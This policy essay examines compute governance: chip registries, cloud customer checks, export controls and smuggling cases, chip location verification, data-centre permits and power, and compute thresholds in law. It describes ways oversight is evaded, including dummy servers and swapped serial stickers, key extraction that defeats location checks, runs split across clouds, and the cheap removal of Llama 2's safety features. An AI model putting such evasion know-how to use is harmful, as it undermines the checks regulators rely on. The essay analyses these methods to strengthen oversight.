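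A chip registry would record who holds each advanced AI chip and where. The factory would give every chip a unique identity and report it to the regulator. Each later holder, such as the packaging company, the server maker, the reseller and the data centre, would report when it received the chip and who it passed it on to. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin with. That list is already out of date, though an updated one would still be short. Broadcom now ships large numbers of Google's chips, Google sells some of them to other companies, and Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI own large data centres.

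The registry also needs a way to assign blame. Under a chain of custody, the last company on record is responsible for a missing chip, so every seller has a reason to find out who its buyer is.

A foundry might also make chips that it doesn't report. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists countermeasures already used in arms control. Inspectors could keep accounts of the chip-making machines as well as the chips, install sensors on the production line, look for undeclared machines and monitor everything that passes through the factory gates. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now, since nobody can build an advanced one without machines that only ASML sells.

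Auditors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips and 5% are missing. If an auditor asks to see 60 chips picked at random from the registry, the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or under 5%. If only 1% are missing, the auditor has to check about 300 chips for the same confidence. This works only if the auditor chooses the chips, arrives without much warning and can tell a real chip from a fake.

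Even without a registry, a regulator could learn a lot about who owns AI chips. Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

A registry that began with new chips would close much of this gap fairly quickly. The world's stock of AI compute has been tripling each year. At that rate, chips made after the start date would make up about two thirds of it after one year and eight ninths after two. Older chips would enter the registry only if their owners declared them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared chips the weakest point of any such system, because a small facility leaves fewer traces than a large one. If developers learn to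 train dangerous models with less compute, smaller hidden stocks will start to matter.

The regulator would know which companies own enough chips to train a frontier model and roughly where those chips are, but not who was using them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs.

### Identity checks and usage reports from cloud companies

Governments already make companies in other industries check their customers. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and banks keep records that help the police trace illegal money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out compute. A cloud company would verify who its largest customers are and who owns them, record how much compute they use, and report very large training runs to the regulator.

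Cloud companies already have most of this information because they charge by the chip-hour. An Nvidia H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs at least 28 million H100-hours. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days used about 22 million and cannot have done such a run on them. But chips usually run well below their top speed. At 30% of it, the same run would take about 94 million H100-hours, so a regulator cannot tell from the bill alone whether a customer that used between 28 million and 94 million did such a run.

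Network traffic helps distinguish training from other work. Chips that serve a finished model to the public constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other. Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies could tell the two apart and measure the compute without reading a customer's code. A developer might split a training run between several cloud companies to stay below the reporting limit with each. Only a regulator that receives reports from all of these companies could add up the parts, and collecting those reports is much easier when there are few companies.

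Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required companies to tell the US government about training runs above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a very capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In November 2026 the United States brought back customer checks for a different purpose, to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule from the agency that runs US export controls, requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced AI chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include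 China. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is only about 760 H100s, which would need more than four years at full speed to complete 10^26 operations. The rule counts linked data centres together to stop companies from avoiding the limit by spreading their use across several sites.

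This shows that a government can quickly impose detailed duties on cloud companies. But the rule concerns foreign customers and does not require reports on how OpenAI or Anthropic uses the chips it rents in the United States.

Reports from cloud companies are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company are the same. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's use of its own data centres, since a developer could otherwise escape them by becoming its own supplier, but a company like Google would then be reporting on itself. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025, the three developers that work mainly on their own or their parent companies' hardware, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, had about half of the top five developers' compute. The regulator could check self-reports on that half against the chip registry, but not against an independent supplier.

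### Withholding chips from a developer that breaks the rules

A registry and cloud reports help a regulator learn about developers, and control over supply lets it compel them to follow rules. If a developer trained a model without a required safety test, the regulator could order Nvidia and other sellers to stop supplying the developer with chips, and order cloud companies to suspend its access. Belfield prefers to set the condition in advance, allowing a company to build up a large stock of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight.

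A suspension of cloud access would stop OpenAI or Anthropic almost at once. An order to halt chip deliveries would work much more slowly, because a developer that owns its chips could keep using them and finish any training run already under way. It would fall behind as its competitors kept buying. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2025, and at that pace a competitor that started with equal compute would have twice as much as the sanctioned company after six months and four times as much after a year. Belfield argues that stockpiling offers little protection, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

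Sastry and colleagues would have the regulator decide whether to suspend a customer, because cloud companies earn money by granting access and would tend to be lenient. They also describe a more flexible version, in which a developer must submit audit results before using large amounts of compute to deploy a model. A regulator could then withhold only the compute for that deployment.

Chips could in principle enforce such rules themselves. A small processor on each chip would check for a signed digital certificate, and the chip would slow down or stop when the certificate expired. This would let a regulator restrict chips that a developer already owns. Another proposal would limit how fast a group of chips can exchange data with others, so that nobody could combine many groups into a large training cluster. Sastry and colleagues call these ideas speculative. Hackers who gained control of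 the certificates could disable a whole data centre, and a government could abuse the same control.

The best evidence on withholding chips comes from US export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips, failed, and returned to Nvidia's, which suggests that buyers find it hard to replace the best hardware, but also that the controls had not cut DeepSeek off completely. It is uncertain how far this applies to a domestic developer, which has local customers and employees to defend it but would find it much harder to obtain chips in secret.

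### Smuggling as a test of chip tracking

Export controls already require sellers to know where advanced chips end up, so smuggling gives some idea of how a registry might fail. In 2024 Belfield wrote that most assessments considered smuggling small. Since then US prosecutors have brought several large cases, and by 1 December 2026 there were five, with 14 defendants (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Four cases had a combined value of $974 million (Faisal, *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). The largest case concerns employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer and at least $2.5 billion of equipment (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026).

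These cases total about $3.5 billion, which would buy roughly 87,000 chips if each chip, with its share of the server, cost $40,000. This is less than half a percent of the world's stock, but 87,000 H100s in one place, running at 30% of their top speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The real number of chips could be much higher, since the cases cover only the schemes prosecutors have found, or lower, since most of the charges have not been proven.

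In the pattern Faisal describes, a front company buys the hardware legally from a US supplier, the paperwork names a buyer that never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. The smugglers therefore seldom needed to steal anything. One alleged buyer was a Florida property company that had completed no property deals. Prosecutors say a Houston warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent brand. The US Department of Justice (2026), in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, announced similar charges in October against the owner of a technology company, who allegedly used false documents and routed shipments through third countries.

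Inspections fared badly in the Super Micro case. The company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also say a December 2025 recording shows a broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines the day before a visit by US inspectors. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. One of Super Micro's founders has pleaded not guilty, and another defendant is at large. If the allegations are true, a registry that relied on serial numbers and announced visits would have shown all 2,107 servers in the right place.

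Employees of the main suppliers may also take part in smuggling. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, and calls the case the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

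These cases show a gap in the argument from concentration. Few companies make chips, but many server makers, resellers and brokers handle them afterwards, and the alleged diversions took place among these intermediaries. The November rule is meant to narrow the gap by requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. The US Senate has also unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, 2026, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*).

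Smuggling matters less for oversight of the largest developers than these sums suggest. OpenAI and Meta can openly buy more chips than any smuggler could supply, and both would have much to lose from a secret purchase. Smuggling mainly helps developers that a government does not know about or cannot reach.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip that could prove its location would make forged paperwork and swapped stickers much less useful. In the most developed method, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the server is in Singapore, a chip just across the border in Malaysia can reply within a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip.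 A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal, so the chip can never seem closer than it is.

The method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and puts it in another device near the server. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this, and estimated in 2024 that better ones would take at least two years to develop. They were considering attacks by the most capable governments. Commercial smugglers are much less capable, so a simple version could still stop a good deal of smuggling. The regulator would also have to decide what to do about chips that never reply, since some may be broken or disconnected for good reasons.

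In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill (Senator Jim Banks' website, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including this group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

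The bill may turn out weaker than its purpose suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to meet its requirement: facility inspections, written assurances from companies, or location signals from the chips. Written assurances would add little, since the smugglers allegedly succeeded by using false documents. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Democratic congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

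*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, criticises the version that the House committee passed because it refers to "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The Super Micro case supports the first criticism, because the alleged sticker-swapping depended on knowing when the inspectors would come. The text that Rehman quotes also covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it would help to enforce export controls but would not give a regulator information about chips in American data centres.

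### Which governments can reach the suppliers

The companies at the main control points are spread over several countries. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the five places whose cooperation matters most. He sees their small number and good relations with Washington as an advantage.

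The United States can act alone to some extent because its export rules also apply to many goods made abroad with American technology. The November rule applies this power to foundries and packaging companies. When they make an advanced processor for a designer the US government has not approved, they must presume it is a restricted AI chip, and the rule removes some of the ways they could show otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on a handful of manufacturers, most of them outside the United States.

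Other governments have much less power over these companies. The European Union can fine a developer or restrict its access to the European market, but it cannot order Nvidia or TSMC to stop supplying an American company in Texas. The Dutch government could restrict ASML's exports, but a shortage of lithography machines would take years to affect a particular developer and would affect everyone else as well. Concentrated hardware therefore mainly strengthens the US government, and only when it chooses to use that power.

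### The suppliers' own interests

Each of these tools requires a private company to do something that may cost it money. Nvidia and the server makers would have to report or refuse sales, and cloud companies would have to investigate and sometimes suspend their largest customers. Concentration makes compliance easier to check, since a team of inspectors can follow a few companies closely. It also leaves the regulator with no other company to turn to if one resists, or if the regulator needs independent advice about what the chips can do. In the dispute over location checks, for example, the main evidence on whether they are feasible came from the company that would have to build them.

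Reporting also creates risks for the companies that comply. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's records of everyone's compute would be valuable to spies and competitors. Staff who moved between the regulator and a developer could take that knowledge with them. Suppliers therefore have legitimate as well as selfish reasons to resist broad reporting duties.

### What chip records cannot show

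Even with a perfect registry and honest cloud reports, a regulator would learn little about what a model can do. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies cannot currently confirm which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Methods that would let a customer prove such things without disclosing its secrets need more research.

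Compute is also a poor guide to danger outside general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the threshold in Biden's order. The order accordingly set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Changing a model after training may also take very little compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, with one graphics processor and $200, which no chip registry or cloud report would have picked up.

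Compute records help a regulator decide whom to question. If they show that a developer has used 94 million H100-hours on one training run, a new frontier model probably exists, and officials can demand to test it.

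## Data centres and electricity: oversight through sites and power

Chip records depend on paperwork, which smugglers have allegedly forged, but electricity use is harder to disguise. A large AI data centre uses as much power as a city and needs rows of outdoor cooling equipment. Its owner also needs permission from several public bodies, none of which has to rely on Nvidia or TSMC for information.

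*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), put data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

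Much of this growth may come from a small number of sites. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the outlook counts 93 large sites designed for AI, with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts (GW). If companies finished all of them by 2030 and ran them at 60% to 80% of capacity, the sites would use about 260 to 350 TWh a year, at least half of the growth the IEA expects.

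### What one gigawatt contains

Analysts usually measure a data centre by its IT power, the electricity its computers can draw at full load. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to convert this into a number of chips. Nvidia's GB200 servers need about 1.74 watts of IT power for every watt their AI chips use. Each chip uses up to 1,200 watts, so one gigawatt of IT power can run about 480,000 of them. The table gives the other requirements of such a site.

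| Requirement | Estimate for 1 GW of IT power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.2 million H100-equivalents | Ratio at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas |
| Cost | $38 billion | $26 billion for servers and networks, $12 billion for construction and land |
| Peak demand | 1.2 to 1.4 GW | Adds cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies |
| Electricity per year | 6 to 10 TWh | Average use of 60% to 80% of capacity |
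| Cooling | At least 33 towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide | Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska |
| Land | About 3.5 square kilometres | The whole Abilene site, planned for 1.2 GW in total |

Some of these figures vary a good deal between sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power but only 818,000 H100-equivalents, because Amazon's chips perform fewer operations per watt. Land area is a worse guide to capacity. Epoch AI measured Colossus 1 in Memphis at 0.39 square kilometres, a ninth of Abilene's area, although it has about a quarter of Abilene's planned power.

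A site with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, running at 30% of its top speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three days. Much smaller sites could do the same work in a few months, so a regulator that watches only the largest sites would miss others where a developer could train a powerful model.

### Finding sites from above and on paper

Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. It counts the cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to work out the IT power. At Google's Omaha site, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

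Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Permits help to correct such mistakes. A data centre normally needs an air permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity, often with blueprints and the owner's name. Plans for one Anthropic site include 238 emergency generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Generator capacity used to indicate roughly how much power a site needed, but some of the largest sites now install much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

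Utilities hold further information, because a company must tell them how much power it wants and when. In July 2024, Memphis's utility published a satellite image marking two substations for xAI, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how an analyst later spotted a third substation, similar in size to the larger one, and inferred another 150 MW. The utility's announcement confirmed this.

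Overseers can also use images to check companies' claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image taken less than three weeks before the announcement shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its original opening date also proved unrealistic.

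By December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute (90% interval 30% to 79%). The rest is harder to find because it includes many sites below 100 MW, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. A government with legal power to demand records should find more than a research institute that relies mainly on public sources. Searching public sources also works in countries that would never hand over their chip records, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China.

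Like chip records, images and permits seldom show which developer is using the computers, because cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret.

### Public bodies that can refuse or delay a site

Shortages of grid capacity make public decisions about power more important. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide, including power plants, storage and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole power system now uses at its peak (Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). In the United States, four kinds of authority have a role in these decisions.

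| Authority | What it decides | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Local councils | Zoning, building permits and some tax breaks | Limits on size, noise and water use, or no data centre at all |
| State utility commissions | Electricity prices, and in many states a utility's contracts and new power plants | Demand forecasts, deposits and minimum payments |
| Environmental agencies | Air and water permits | Pollution controls, equipment lists, monitoring and fines |
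| Grid operators and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Transmission between states, wholesale markets and some connection terms | Technical studies and cuts in consumption during emergencies |

None of these bodies judges whether an AI model is safe. They have no staff to test models, and a council would probably lose in court if it rejected a site because of what a developer's model might do. Their conditions also bind the owner or operator of a site, which may not be the developer. For example, SpaceXAI remains responsible for the turbines at Colossus 1, although Anthropic is the tenant.

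### Ballots and a Texas law

Local voters used some of this power on 3 November 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 states, of which the industry won only one. Ohio had 21 of them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 MW and five banned all data centres. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

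Voters' main concerns were electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes the results as the outcome of a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. The votes show that large sites attract opposition that wealthy companies cannot easily overcome. But they give towns little influence over AI development itself, since a company can look for another town. Even a site within the 25 MW limit could hold more than 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in five or six months.

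State rules are broader. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to customers that ask for 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection, disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state, and describe their backup generators. Sites that connect after 2025 must also be able to reduce their consumption when the grid operator orders it in an emergency.

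Developers often propose the same project to several utilities, which makes future demand look larger than it is. The duty to reveal duplicate requests addresses this. A state that collects these disclosures also learns about planned data centres before satellite images could show them.

### Secrecy, special contracts and tax breaks

The same dependence on public permission gives companies a reason to influence the officials who grant it. Companies often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before revealing who is behind a project. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington reported in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed them. A company may have a good reason for secrecy, such as keeping land prices from rising, but secrecy prevents residents and independent experts from checking its promises until the deal is nearly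 done.

In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to keep Google's water use from a newspaper, arguing that it was a trade secret. Google paid the city's legal costs. The city dropped the case in 2022, and the records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. A city that fights to keep a company's secret from its own residents, at the company's expense, is closer to capture than one that has only signed a confidentiality agreement.

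OpenAI's planned site in Saline Township, Michigan, will get all its power from the utility DTE Energy, and the project will pay for a battery system, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. DTE asked the state commission to approve the contracts without a full hearing and published them with large parts blacked out. The commission agreed in December 2025 but set conditions to protect other customers. Without a hearing, critics had little chance to test the figures behind the deal, so it is hard to tell whether the conditions are strict enough.

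In Louisiana, regulators approved three gas plants in 2025 to supply Meta's Hyperion site. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, while such plants usually run for 30 or more, so other customers may have to pay for them if Meta leaves. Data centres don't necessarily raise household bills. The think tank ITIF argues in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* that when costs reach households depends on market rules. The IEA says that a large, steady customer can lower prices where a system has spare capacity.

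Tax breaks can be worth more than any fee a regulator is likely to charge. More than 30 US states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6% rate, the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre saves about $1.6 billion on $26 billion of servers and networks, and saves again when it replaces the chips. States compete for these projects, so a governor may see strict conditions as a risk to the investment. But tax deals leave a public record, and Epoch AI used one such agreement to study a site in Texas.

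### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI built Colossus 1 faster than the grid could supply it and brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. The Federation of American Scientists says that the company had permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. A plane that flew over the site on 31 March 2025 photographed 35. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

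This case supports both sides of the argument. The turbines were too large to hide, and xAI changed course within months once residents had a photograph. But a privately commissioned flight exposed the discrepancy, even though inspectors could have counted the turbines from the road. The company also eventually received a permanent permit.

The dispute then moved a few kilometres south to Southaven, Mississippi. Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, reports that the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over 27 turbines there that power the company's second Memphis data centre. The NAACP alleges that xAI installed them between August and December 2025 without the permits or pollution controls that federal law requires. The alleged emissions exceed 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit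 over xAI data center pollution*.

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue when regulators have not done so, a right that the environmental law group Earthjustice calls an "essential backstop" (*Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). The US Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's air permit suit against xAI to end it, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP to establish its power to end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

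xAI's own attempt to have the case dismissed also failed, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported on 1 November. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The Justice Department's intervention is weaker evidence of capture than it may seem, because the Trump administration wants companies to build data centres quickly and might have taken the same position without pressure from xAI. But xAI's parent lobbies the federal government, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, the government tried to stop a private group from enforcing a law that regulators had not enforced.

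Fines alone may not deter this kind of conduct, because a company could lose more by leaving its hardware idle than by starting its turbines and risking the fine. If $26 billion of servers and networks lose their value over five years, leaving them idle costs about $14 million a day. In 2025 the Clean Air Act allowed fines of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if a court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. A court order to shut the turbines down, which the NAACP is seeking, would be a much stronger deterrent.

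### A few very large customers

A utility regulator can watch one gigawatt customer more easily than the million homes that use the same amount of electricity, because it has only one contract to read, one site to inspect and one reduction to order in an emergency. But losing a customer that large, unlike losing one home, can leave the utility with power plants and lines that nobody else needs, so once these are built, the regulator has a reason to keep the customer happy.

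Regulators can reduce this dependence by setting terms for all large customers before negotiating with any of them. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission told AEP Ohio to make new data centres above 25 MW pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. Connection requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the withdrawn projects were probably speculative, so the rule gave the utility a better idea of real demand as well as protecting other customers.

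Companies can look for states with easier terms, and Epoch AI notes that they favour places with plentiful gas and less "red tape". Yet Texas had 14 of the large sites in Epoch's database in late 2026, more than any other state, and Ohio tied for second with seven. Many of these projects began before the new rules, so it is too early to conclude that the rules have not affected where companies build. But access to power appears to matter enough that a state with plenty of it can impose conditions. Companies may find it easier to exploit smaller differences between neighbouring authorities, as xAI's move across the Mississippi border suggests, although federal air pollution law applies on both sides.

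Companies can also avoid the grid by generating power on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of gas plants at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but calculates that to keep the supply reliable, companies must build 30% to 70% more capacity than they need. Turbines are also scarce. An off-grid site avoids many of a utility commission's conditions but needs a more demanding air permit, and its turbines make it easier to spot from above. Most data centre operators still prefer a grid connection, and the plan for Abilene was to use gas first and connect later.

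Developers can move individual sites abroad, and a data centre in Malaysia already has the fifth-largest IT power in Epoch AI's database. Moving the whole industry would be much harder. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 90% of Britain's generating capacity or half of France's. Most frontier compute will therefore probably stay where American or Chinese authorities control the power supply for the next few years.

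## Whether concentrated hardware means few frontier developers

Having few chip suppliers does not by itself limit the number of AI developers. TSMC and Nvidia could serve a hundred developers as easily as five, and Nvidia would probably prefer the hundred, because very large customers bargain harder and design their own chips. A regulator will have few developers to watch only if training a frontier model costs more than most companies can pay, or if the owners of large data centres refuse to rent to newcomers. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the high cost of training.

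### Compute thresholds in current law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations. The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Kumar and Manning note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold.

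California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, an approach that an analysis for the California State Assembly calls "very light-touch". The state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions.

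New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The original version, signed in December 2025, counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. A March 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's test of $500 million in revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's financial regulator will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

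These laws apply to few companies so far. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had made 23 of them. Another 22 models might also have passed the threshold, so EU law probably covers between 12 and 30 companies in late 2026. Some Chinese developers on the list may have no obligations under it because they do not offer their models in the EU.

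Only two of the 33 models, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had passed 10^26, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. But SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five largest American developers, had enough compute at the end of 2025 to finish a 10^26 run in about five days, so all five have very probably passed California's threshold by now. All five also meet its revenue test. Any of Amazon, Microsoft and the largest Chinese technology groups may have passed the threshold too, which gives a rough total of five to ten developers. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of only four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

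### What a frontier training run costs

In a well-run cluster, an H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak speed. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $140 million, and 100,000 chips finish it in 29 days. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and takes the same number of chips about three days.

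A new developer has to spend more than the price of the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and saw the same pattern at other AI companies. A newcomer also has to pay for failed attempts and for researchers whom much richer companies want to hire.

New York's original test would have covered almost every frontier developer, because a single training run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at these prices. Under the revenue test, a start-up that raises billions of dollars but sells nothing avoids the fuller duties, no matter how large its models are.

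The cost of a fixed amount of compute falls as hardware improves. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically provided about 30% more compute per dollar each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites research in which compute per dollar doubled about every two years. The table shows how each rate would change the cost of 10^26 operations and the number of companies able to pay it, assuming that ten can pay today and that halving the price doubles the number.

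| Years from now | Cost at 30% a year | Companies | Cost if performance per dollar doubles every two years | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 10 | $139 million | 10 |
| 1 | $107 million | 13 | $98 million | 14 |
| 3 | $63 million | 22 | $49 million | 28 |
| 5 | $37 million | 37 | $25 million | 57 |

Prices can also rise in the short run. AI chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026 as demand outgrew supply. If the price rose from $2 to $2.60, the same run would cost about $180 million, and fewer companies could pay for it.

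Growing budgets bring companies over the thresholds faster than cheaper chips do. Spending on the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year. A company that can just afford a $14 million run today and triples its budget annually will have about $125 million in two years. By then, the 10^26 operations in California's threshold will cost about $82 million at the slower rate of improvement. Companies that the EU's threshold covers now could therefore pass California's within two years if investors keep paying for larger runs.

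### More developers reach each capability, but the largest stay ahead

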